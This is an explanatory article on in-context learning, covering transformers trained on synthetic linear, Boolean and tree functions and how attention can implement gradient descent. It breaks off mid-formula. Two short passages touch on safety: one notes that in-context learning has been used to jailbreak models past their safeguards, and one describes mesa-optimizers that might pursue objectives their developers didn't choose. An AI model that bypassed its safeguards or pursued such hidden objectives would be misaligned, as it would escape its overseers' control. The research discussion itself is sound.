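# Transformers Trained on Synthetic Functions as a Model of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models

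## What is in-context learning, and why study it with made-up functions?

In-context learning occurs when a model uses examples or other information in its prompt to improve its predictions, while its weights stay fixed. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Teaching one a new task used to mean training it further, which changes the weights. With in-context learning, a user types a few solved problems into the prompt, and the model solves the next problem.

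In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it on more than two dozen datasets with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt holds only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds a single solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, give a short example of a few-shot prompt, "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which the model should continue with "dog". The older method, fine-tuning, trained the model further for each task, typically on thousands of examples or more.

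On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The examples helped, but GPT-3 got most of its score without them. They may have taught the model something new, or only shown it what sort of answer was wanted. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open, using "in-context learning" to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognizing one already seen in training. The two are hard to tell apart in a model trained on much of the internet, which is a large part of why researchers turned to made-up functions.

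### Two senses of the term

In the narrow sense, in-context learning means using examples to work out a rule that links inputs to outputs, as in the French prompt. In the broad sense, it means any use of context that lowers prediction error. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses the broad sense and measures it as the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A token is a word or a piece of one. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. The paper acknowledges that this measure is too general to isolate any particular behaviour.

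Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) go further in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, treating learning from examples as one narrow part of a range that also includes following an instruction, continuing a time series and working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", for example, only the rest of the sentence makes clear what "it" is. They observe that most theoretical work has dealt with learning from examples. Most of the synthetic experiments do too, which limits what we can learn from them about instructions or role-play.

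Safety researchers want to know what a model will learn from its prompt because developers test a model before release, but users write most of its prompts afterwards. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, argue that without understanding in-context learning, it is hard to predict how it might change a model's behaviour in deployment, where it could enable dangerous new capabilities or bypass safeguards. People have already used it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. They also discuss whether a model might run a learned optimization procedure, with its own learned objective, while it reads the prompt. Small transformers can do this in controlled experiments, but Anwar, Saparov and colleagues considered it unclear whether language models do. Gan,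 Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, still call the theory of large language models "disproportionately nascent" and list in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain within a single framework.

### What happens inside a transformer

Both these language models and the small models in the synthetic experiments are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more.

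Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions, and at bottom it is a weighted sum. From the vector at each position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the key of every position up to and including $i$, never with later ones, and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

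Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. In a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the position of "it" can give large weights to "chicken" and "road", the two nouns the pronoun might refer to. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

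Each layer adds its result to a running vector at every position instead of replacing what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream and described it as a channel through which layers communicate. A later layer can use a result that an earlier layer added to the stream. Induction heads depend on this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that they require two attention layers to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

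A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to a prediction. The weights are the same in every forward pass, but the activations, which are the vectors computed along the way, differ from prompt to prompt. Anything a model learns in context must therefore be stored in its activations. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the weights as holding a general procedure acquired in training, and the activations as holding what the model has extracted from the current prompt.

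### Fitting a line to three points

What might such a procedure be? The candidates come from ordinary statistics, and a very small dataset is enough to show them at work. Take the inputs 1, 2 and −1 with the outputs 2, 4 and −2, and suppose the rule has the form $y = wx$ with an unknown weight $w$. (This $w$ belongs to the problem. It is not one of the transformer's own weights.)

Least squares picks the $w$ with the smallest sum of squared errors. With one input that gives

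$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{2 + 8 + 2}{1 + 4 + 1} = \frac{12}{6} = 2.$$

For a new input of 3, the prediction is 6.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ to the squared errors, which pulls the fitted weight towards zero. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the weight is $12/6.25 = 1.92$, and the prediction at 3 falls to 5.76. The penalty only makes the fit worse here, because the three points lie exactly on a line. When the outputs contain random noise, a large fitted weight may be partly due to the noise, and some shrinkage improves predictions on average. With several inputs per example, the formula becomes $\hat w_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ lists the outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives least squares, as long as the examples determine a unique answer.

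Gradient descent approaches the least-squares answer in small steps. It starts at $w = 0$, then repeatedly calculates the slope of the error and takes a step downhill. If the error is half the mean squared error, its slope here is $2w - 4$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.72 and 0.976, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 2. After fourteen steps the weight is about 1.91, close to the ridge regression answer. Two different algorithms can therefore give nearly the same prediction, so a good match on one dataset isn't enough to show which of them a transformer uses.

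Bayesian reasoning explains where the ridge penalty comes from. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible weights before any data come in, and the posterior is that distribution updated on the data. Suppose $w$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs have normal noise with variance 0.25. The posterior mean equals the ridge answer when the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. For the three points, the posterior mean is again 1.92, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.2. If the prior is right, predicting with the posterior mean gives the lowest possible expected squared error.

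That proviso matters a good deal. If the prior allowed only two weights, −1 and 1.5, nearly all the probability would be on 1.5 after the same three points, and the best prediction at 3 would be 4.5. If the function didn't have to be a straight line, the curve $2x + (x-1)(x-2)(x+1)$ would also fit all three points, and its value at 3 is 14. Zhao points out that a finite set of examples rarely identifies the rule by itself, so what looks like reasoning from the prompt also draws on a prior acquired in training. Much of the research on synthetic functions is, in effect, an attempt to find out which prior a transformer has acquired.

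Some experiments use sequences of symbols instead of numerical functions. The symbols usually come from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one (or, in higher-order versions, on the last few). A table called the transition matrix gives the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. The natural way to learn an unknown chain is to count how often each symbol follows another. In the sequence a b a b b a, the symbol a has been followed by b twice and by a never, so b is the better guess for what comes next. A Bayesian whose prior treats all transition probabilities as equally likely adds one to each count and puts the chance of b at 3/4.

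### The formal setup

Garg and colleagues turned the narrow sense of in-context learning into a precise problem. They start from a function class $\mathcal F$, a family of functions such as all linear functions of 20 inputs. One member of the family is a task; in the linear case, a task is one choice of weights. Each prompt then comes about as follows:

1. Draw a function $f$ at random from a distribution $D_{\mathcal F}$ over the class.
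2. Draw inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and a query $x_{\text{query}}$ independently from a distribution $D_{\mathcal X}$.
3. Compute the output for each input, then form the prompt $P$ by listing every input followed by its output, with the query at the end.
4. Have the model $M$ predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$.

The model learns the class in context, up to an error $\epsilon$, if

$$\mathbb E_P\big[\ell\big(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big] \le \epsilon,$$

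where $\ell$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The three-point dataset with a query of 3 becomes a prompt of seven numbers, 1, 2, 2, 4, −1, −2, 3, and the right answer is 6.

The definition concerns an average over random functions, so a model can satisfy it and still fail badly on rare members of the class. It also doesn't restrict how the model is trained, so a language model trained only on text could in principle satisfy it. This makes it possible to compare language models with models trained on synthetic functions.

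A synthetic model, in contrast, trains only on this problem. Its weights start random. At each training step, the experimenters generate a fresh batch of prompts, and the model predicts every output in the sequence from the pairs before it, so it predicts the first from no examples, the second from one, and so on. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. The model receives the numbers as vectors, so it has no vocabulary. After training, the experimenters keep the weights fixed and test the model on new functions. Learning thus happens at two levels, slowly as the weights change over millions of prompts and quickly within each forward pass. This is called meta-learning. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 in the same terms, although nobody had designed the tasks in its training text.

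### What made-up functions buy, and what they cost

The main attraction of made-up functions is that the best prediction method is known. For noiseless linear functions, no method beats least squares, and for normally distributed weights and noise, no method beats ridge regression with the right penalty. An experimenter can therefore measure how far a transformer falls short of the optimum after any number of examples. In the first such experiments, a small transformer came close to least squares. This is harder than a linear target may suggest, because the least-squares formula divides by a quantity that depends on all the inputs in the prompt, so the model has to compute a new estimator for every prompt.

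Experimenters also control the data completely. They can choose how many distinct tasks a model sees in training, hold others back, add noise, or test on inputs unlike any from training. They have no comparable control over a large text collection. Anwar and colleagues remark that there may be no obvious way even to count the tasks in unstructured text.

Synthetic training data also contains no human writing, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is learning a task from its prompt. GPT-3 was trained on plenty of French before anyone showed it "maison → house", so the prompt may have done little more than activate that knowledge. A synthetic model has no such knowledge of a newly drawn weight vector. It may have memorized weight vectors from its training, but an experimenter who has the full list of them can check. The models are also small enough to reverse-engineer. Elhage and colleagues,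 who wanted to do this for transformers partly to anticipate safety problems, began with models of at most two layers for this reason.

Made-up functions lack the features that distinguish text. Zhao notes that the linear-regression setup "deliberately removes language semantics". Words in a prompt carry meaning, and a language model can use that meaning before it has seen any examples. Some of its behaviour has no counterpart among random linear functions. Lampinen and colleagues cite a finding that a list of problems without solutions can substantially improve a language model's performance, whereas a list of inputs without outputs gives no information about a random weight vector. Text also mixes many kinds of task without marking where one ends and the next begins, while a model trained on synthetic functions typically learns from one family in one fixed format. Anwar and colleagues say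 linear regression may be too simple for its findings to carry over to real language models, and they ask for abstract settings that are closer to the structure of language but that researchers can still analyse.

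## Which kinds of function can a transformer learn from examples?

Garg and colleagues tried four function classes: linear functions, linear functions that depend on only 3 of their 20 inputs, decision trees, and small neural networks. They trained a separate transformer from scratch for each class. Each transformer used an architecture from the GPT-2 family, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. Training the one for linear functions took seven hours on a single graphics card.

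Each input was a list of 20 numbers that Garg and colleagues drew from a standard normal distribution. They appended 19 zeros to each output to match the length of the inputs, and a learned linear map turned both into embeddings. They trained the model for 500,000 steps on 64 new prompts per step, or 32 million in all, to minimize the squared error averaged over every position in the prompt. They scaled the reported errors so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

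### Linear functions

With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and least squares picks the smallest. Its expected error after $k$ examples is $1 - k/20$, which is 0.5 at ten examples and zero from 20 onwards. The transformer's error was close to this, at 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Two cruder methods, averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples and estimating the weights as the average of $y_i x_i$, did far worse.

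The slope of a linear function is its weight vector, so the researchers also measured how the transformer's prediction changed when they slightly changed the query. With 20 or more examples, the prediction's slope pointed almost exactly along the true weight vector. With fewer, it pointed along the part of the weight vector that could be determined from the examples.

The transformer can't have achieved these results by storing the weight vectors from training and looking up the best match, because random vectors in 20 dimensions are rarely close together. Even the best match among 32 million stored vectors would give an average error of 0.216, while the transformer's was below 0.001. In a second experiment, the researchers drew all training prompts from just 10,000 weight vectors. The best stored vector would then give an error of about 0.5, yet the transformer was nearly as accurate as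 the model trained without this limit. With 1,000 vectors it still learned something useful, and later experiments tested how many training tasks are needed for this ability to appear. A model could in principle combine stored vectors instead of choosing one, but finding the combination that fits the examples is itself a form of regression.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Next the researchers added noise to the example outputs in the prompts, although the transformer had trained only on exact outputs from linear functions. Its error stayed close to that of least squares except near 20 examples, where both had similar peaks. Least squares peaks there because it has just enough parameters to fit the noise exactly. Ridge regression would have done better, but training without noise doesn't reward a model for learning it.

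In another test, every example had the same pattern of plus and minus signs across its 20 coordinates, so all the examples lay in one orthant (the 20-dimensional version of a quadrant). The query almost always lay in a different one. The error was 0.062 at 20 examples and 0.004 at 40. Garg and colleagues describe the model as unaffected, which slightly overstates the result, since these errors are about three and seven times the usual ones. They are still much too small for a method that copies from nearby examples. The model was also accurate when inputs were confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, with its error falling to 0.0014 by 20 examples. When the query was at right angles to every example, so that the examples carried no information about it, the model correctly predicted a value close to zero.

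Changing the size of the inputs increased the error much more. With 40 examples, tripling the inputs raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third raised it to 0.30. Least squares has zero error at either scale. Tripling the weight vector instead gave an error of only 0.028. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model kept up with least squares for ten examples, but then its error stopped improving. Larger models did better with uneven inputs and mismatched orthants, but showed no clear trend with rescaled inputs. The transformer's predictions approximate least squares over the range of inputs it trained on, and later work found other shifts that make the approximation fail.

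### Sparse functions, trees and networks

If only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero, least squares is no longer the best method. Lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. With ten examples, the transformer's error was 0.09 and Lasso's was 0.08. The expected error of least squares is still 0.5. The transformer came close to Lasso's error in one forward pass, although Lasso has no closed-form solution and needs repeated rounds of optimization.

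The decision trees had depth 4. Evaluating one means checking whether a particular coordinate is positive, moving left or right accordingly, and repeating this until the fourth check leads to one of 16 leaves, each holding a number. With 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12. The error was 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and 0.80 for an algorithm that greedily builds a single tree.

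After 100 examples from a two-layer neural network with 100 hidden units, the transformer had an error of 0.17, as did a network of the same shape trained on those examples with a variant of gradient descent. The same transformer could also learn linear functions, which were not in its training data. Its error on them after the same number of examples was 0.01, compared with 0.003 for the network trained by gradient descent.

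A transformer can get these results with far fewer than 9.5 million weights. In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a single layer with 0.79 million weights repeatedly, adding the original prompt back in each time. Looping suits iterative methods such as gradient descent. The looped model matched the 12-layer transformer on linear functions and beat it on sparse functions and trees. It needed more than 12 passes through its layer, so it didn't save computation.

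### Why a transformer can beat XGBoost

The transformer beat XGBoost by a factor of five, but it had been trained on the same distribution of decision trees that generated the test problems. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the transformer discovered a better algorithm, though Garg and colleagues raise the possibility of reverse-engineering one. Training pushes the transformer towards the posterior mean for that distribution, which no other method can beat on average. It was trained on millions of trees, all of depth 4, with every split at zero and every leaf value drawn from the same normal distribution, and it could build all of this into its weights. XGBoost is a general-purpose program and had only the 100 examples in the prompt.

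The researchers tuned XGBoost's settings, but none of those settings can express that every split is at zero. When they gave XGBoost only the sign of each coordinate, its error fell from 0.62 to 0.31, closing more than 60% of the gap with the transformer's 0.12. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from other regularities in the training trees. It is also unclear how close 0.12 is to the best possible error, because nobody has a practical optimal algorithm for this problem.

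Real data is a fairer test because the experimenters did not generate it. TabPFN is a family of transformers trained on synthetic tables and then used on real ones, with the real training rows supplied as context. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the model as learning to approximate Bayesian inference over its synthetic training distribution. The first version handled only a thousand rows of clean numerical data. The version in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) accepts up to 50,000 rows and outperforms tuned XGBoost in a single forward pass. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), models of this type have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. So the advantage can carry over to real problems, presumably when the synthetic tables are varied enough to resemble them, unlike data generated from trees of one fixed depth.

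### Boolean functions

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, ran the same kind of experiment on functions that take a string of bits and return one bit. A conjunction, for example, returns 1 only if every condition on a list holds, such as "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1". On random inputs a conjunction returns 0 nearly every time, so they adjusted the inputs so that at least 30% of the answers in each prompt were 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the last input of the prompt. The small network is again trained from scratch on the prompt's examples.

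| Function class | Returns 1 when | Bits | Prompt length | Nearest neighbour | Small network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | all listed conditions hold | 28 | 70 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| 3-term DNF | at least one of three conjunctions holds | 28 | 100 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Majority | most bits in a hidden subset are 1 | 28 | 100 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Integer half-spaces | a weighted sum of the bits passes a threshold | 20 | 70 | 70.0 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
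| Sparse parity, 2 bits | an odd number of 2 hidden bits are 1 | 10 | 140 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Sparse parity, 3 bits | an odd number of 3 hidden bits are 1 | 20 | 140 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
| Parity | an odd number of bits in a hidden subset are 1 | 20 | 140 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

The transformer learned conjunctions perfectly and did fairly well on most other classes, although the small network beat it on half-spaces. It did no better than chance on parity. The number of possible functions doesn't explain this difference, since there are over 22 trillion conjunctions of 28 bits but only 45 parities of 2 bits chosen from 10. A program that checked all 45 pairs would usually find the right one after about ten examples. Even full parity can be solved efficiently, because each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and 140 equations are plenty for 20 unknowns.

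Parity is hard to learn because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that gets all but one of the hidden bits right does no better than chance. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) calls the parity of a whole string, in a sense, the most sensitive Boolean function, since flipping any one bit changes the answer. Gradient descent depends on small improvements, and parity offers hardly any. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on sparse parity, the gradients fell almost to zero within a few iterations. Parity is also hard outside in-context learning. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that, at modest input sizes, transformers fail to learn parity even as a single fixed rule stored in their weights.

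Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which classes are hard to learn. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is, didn't predict this. The average correlation between two functions from the same class was a better predictor. It was 95% for conjunctions, 21% for majority and about zero for parity. But it was also about zero for half-spaces, on which the transformer scored 86%. The measure probably fails here because it averages positive and negative correlations. Two half-spaces can strongly agree or strongly disagree, and these cases cancel out, whereas two different parities are always uncorrelated. The researchers say the question is still open.

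Transformers learned sparse parity when they were trained on prompts that began with more informative examples. These examples formed a teaching sequence, a short list that identifies the function uniquely. For sparse parity, the list can contain one input for each relevant bit, with that bit set to 1 and all others set to 0. The transformers answered every query after the sequence correctly. They can evidently compute the parity of a few bits once the relevant bits are identified, so the hard part is identifying those bits.

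For conjunctions, a transformer trained only on ordinary prompts got no benefit from a teaching sequence, and one trained only on prompts with teaching sequences did badly without them. A transformer trained on an equal mixture did nearly as well as possible on both kinds of prompt. It had learned two methods, and it used the one that needed fewer examples when the prompt contained a teaching sequence.

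### Plateaus and curricula

At first, transformers seemed unable to learn sparse parity. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of up to 24 layers for a million steps on the 2-bit version and got no better than chance. Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, solved it with two layers. But Mamba performed poorly at retrieving stored vectors from its context, which transformers do easily. A transformer with one Mamba block before its attention layers learned sparse parity almost as efficiently as Mamba.

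*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) then showed that an ordinary transformer can learn sparse parity if it trains on other function classes at the same time. When trained only on the 2-bit version, the model had still not begun to improve after a million steps. With one other class added, it began to improve after 26,500 steps on average, and with five others, after 2,300. The total number of prompts per step stayed the same, so each class had fewer prompts when more classes were added. Training on other classes also shortened the plateau for linear regression, from 35,600 steps to 1,900. The difficulty with sparse parity was therefore in training the transformer rather than in its architecture.

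The delay before learning starts is common. Garg and colleagues had seen it with linear functions, where the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. The plateau's length varied from run to run and tended to grow with the number of inputs. With 50 inputs, the loss hardly changed in 500,000 training steps.

The researchers trained the models with a curriculum, starting with easy problems and making them harder. At first, only 5 of the 20 input coordinates were nonzero and each prompt had 11 examples. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers added one coordinate and two examples, until all 20 coordinates were in use. This often made training four times faster. With 20 coordinates, the curriculum barely changed the final accuracy, but with 50 it brought the model's error close to the best possible.

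Kim and colleagues found that a model on a plateau has already learned to use the examples to recognize which class the prompt comes from. It then applies the best fixed rule for that class, regardless of which function in the class produced the examples. On 2-bit sparse parity, this gives an accuracy of about 55%. The rule works better than chance because, for example, an input with nine 1s and a single 0 has 36 matching pairs of bits and only 9 mismatched ones, so the hidden pair probably matches. The 53.7% in the table above is therefore not evidence that the transformer was learning the function from its examples.

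It is less clear why a mixture helps. A model that had just left the plateau on one class quickly learned another, which suggests that the classes share some component that is hard to learn. To test whether this component was an induction head, Kim and colleagues first trained models on a retrieval task that an induction head solves. This didn't shorten the later plateaus much, and they did not identify the shared component. In an exception to the general pattern, the mixture did not speed up the learning of sequences generated by random automata.

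Plateaus also appear in a much harder problem. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers to predict number generators whose output is meant to look random. Each generator updates a hidden state by the rule $s_i = (a s_{i-1} + c) \bmod m$, then scrambles and shortens the result to produce each output. The scrambling uses exclusive-or, which is the parity of two bits. With $m = 2^{16}$, models trained on one type of generator predicted sequences with unseen values of $a$ and $c$ almost perfectly after 128 outputs. This goes beyond published attacks on these generators, which require $a$ and $m$ in advance. However, the transformer can learn $m$ and the scrambling rule during training, because they stay the same throughout.

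The number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy grew as $\tfrac12\sqrt m$, or 1,024 at $m = 2^{22}$. At $m = 2^{20}$ and above, direct training failed within the 75,000-step budget. The models succeeded only when Tao and Barkeshli started them from the weights of a model trained on a smaller modulus and mixed in a few of the smaller modulus's easier sequences at the beginning of training.

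## How can a transformer carry out gradient descent without changing its weights?

The transformers in the previous section fitted a new linear function in one forward pass, so they must have done the fitting in their activations. Gradient descent is a natural candidate for the method because each step adds up contributions from all the examples, and attention adds up contributions from other positions. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that the match is exact for linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

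### One step of descent is one layer of attention

Suppose a prompt holds $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_{\text{query}}$, and the aim is to fit $y = w \cdot x$. Take half the mean squared error as the loss:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is just $-\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i$. A step of size $\eta$ in the opposite direction therefore gives

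$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i,$$

and the prediction for the query is

$$w_1 \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}).$$

Without the softmax, an attention head computes $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$. If the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the values are the outputs $y_i$, the query vector is $x_{\text{query}}$, and the result is scaled by $\eta/N$, this is the same as the gradient descent formula. The two methods differ only in the order of operations. Gradient descent builds a weight vector and then applies it to the query, whereas attention multiplies each output by the dot product of its input with the query and adds up the results, so it never computes the weight vector explicitly.

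The three-point dataset has inputs 1, 2 and −1 and outputs 2, 4 and −2. With a query of 3 and a step size of $\eta = 0.3$, so that $\eta/N = 0.1$, gradient descent gives $w_1 = 0.1 \times (2 + 8 + 2) = 1.2$ and a prediction of $3 \times 1.2 = 3.6$. Attention multiplies the query by each input, which gives 3, 6 and −3. Multiplying these by the outputs gives 6, 24 and 6, and a tenth of their sum is also 3.6.

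The third example shows why the softmax is a problem. Its input has the opposite sign to the query, so its score is negative (−3), and multiplying that by the output of −2 correctly raises the prediction. A softmax would turn the score into a small positive weight, and the example would pull the prediction down towards −2.

### How more layers take more steps

The second step of gradient descent depends on the weight vector $w_1$ from the first, which the attention layer doesn't store explicitly. The transformer can change the data instead. Fitting a correction to $w_1$ is equivalent to fitting a new weight vector, starting from zero, to the residuals $y_i - w_1 \cdot x_i$, which are the errors left by $w_1$. If a layer replaces every output with its residual, the next layer can repeat the same computation.

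In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each token holds an input and its output together, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. The query's token is $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$, and it supplies no key or value of its own. The layer's weights are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

The key and query matrices pick out the input part of a token. The value matrix picks out the output part with its sign flipped, and $P$ scales the sum before the layer adds it to the residual stream. $W_0$ is the starting weight vector, which is zero here. Multiplying everything out, the layer's effect on each token is

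$$(x_j,\; y_j) \;\to\; \Big(x_j,\; y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j)\Big) = (x_j,\; y_j - w_1 \cdot x_j).$$

The query's token goes through the same update from a starting value of 0, so it ends up holding minus the prediction, and a final sign flip recovers the answer. Stacking $K$ such layers gives $K$ steps. For the three points the numbers are:

| After layer | Residuals of the three examples | Query's slot | Implied weight | Prediction at 3 |
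|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8, 1.6, −0.8 | −3.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.64, −0.32 | −5.04 | 1.68 | 5.04 |
| 3 | 0.128, 0.256, −0.128 | −5.616 | 1.872 | 5.616 |

Each layer removes 60% of the remaining distance to the correct weight of 2 and prediction of 6. The transformer's own weights are the same in every row, and only the output part of each token changes.

The construction assumes that each input shares a token with its output. In the prompts of Garg and colleagues, as in text, they come one after the other. An extra attention layer can copy each output into the token of its input. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on alternating inputs and outputs, it matched one step of gradient descent, not two, and needed about ten times as much training. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's result at each position became very sensitive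 to the next token and to no other, as expected if that layer had learned to copy. Induction heads also begin with a copying step. The model learned to copy only with a softmax in its first layer, although a softmax complicates the descent step.

### Do trained models find these weights?

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, and training might well find a different solution that predicts equally well. To see what training finds, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions of 10 inputs, with 10 noiseless examples per prompt and new functions at every training step. For comparison, they gave a layer with the same structure the constructed weights and chose its step size by a search over 10,000 tasks.

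The trained and constructed layers had the same loss on new tasks and made nearly identical predictions. The slopes of those predictions with respect to the query, which for a linear method are the implied weight vectors, also nearly matched. Since different algorithms can give similar predictions, the researchers also compared the layers' weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices looked just like the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either.

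The match also held on unfamiliar data. When the researchers made the inputs up to twice as large, the errors of the trained layer and gradient descent rose sharply by the same amount. They then applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, although it had been optimized for a single use. Both methods diverged until the researchers scaled down each update by a quarter, after which both reduced the loss steadily and at the same rate. The shared failures are stronger evidence that the layer carries out gradient descent than the shared successes are, because few other methods would fail in the same way.

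The result depends on varied training data. A layer trained repeatedly on only 128 tasks did not end up close to gradient descent, while one trained on more than about 2,000 matched it almost perfectly. With the softmax restored, a single head could not match one step of gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, because the second can subtract most of the distortion that the softmax introduces in the first.

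Transformers can also do this for nonlinear functions. A feedforward network before the attention layer can turn each input into a set of features, and the attention layer can take its gradient step on those features. In a test on sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, with ten points each, a trained block of this kind closely matched a network whose last layer actually took one gradient step.

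Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained models mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for a trained network that itself runs an optimization procedure. The term reflects a worry that such a network might pursue an objective its developers didn't choose. In these models, the objective optimized inside the network is squared error on the examples in the prompt, which is nearly the same as the objective used to train it.

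### A correction that beats plain gradient descent

With more than one layer, the trained models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the advantage to a second update, which changes the inputs as well as the outputs:

$$x_j \;\to\; x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

This is also linear attention, with the inputs serving as values, so the same head can do it at the same time as the gradient step. The combination is called GD++.

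It helps because the loss is usually steeper in some directions than in others. It is steep where the inputs vary a lot and shallow where they vary little. A single step size has to be small enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction, which makes progress in the shallow ones slow. The correction shrinks the inputs most in the steep directions. If $\lambda$ is the sum of the squared inputs along some direction, which measures the steepness there, the correction turns it into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. In prompts with 25 examples, $\lambda$ ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across tasks, a ratio of about 80. The trained models had $\gamma = 0.099$, and putting this into the formula gives values from 0.095 to 1.5, a ratio of about 16. (The three-point dataset has only one direction, so there a better step size would do just as well.)

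GD++ with a fitted step size and $\gamma$ almost perfectly matched a model that applied one layer twice, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. For a model with five separate layers, the researchers had to fit both numbers for each layer, ten in all. The predictions then agreed closely, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked, so the evidence that the deeper model has the constructed weights is weaker.

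### What is proved about the best single layer

For one layer, theory explains why training ends up here. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights minimize the training loss when the inputs are normal with covariance matrix $\Lambda$ and the weight vectors are standard normal. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, found the same optimum and proved that training reaches it. Their proof assumes unlimited data, infinitesimally small training steps and a particular kind of random starting weights. If the training prompts have $N$ examples, the resulting layer's prediction for a prompt with $M$ examples is

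$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I,$$

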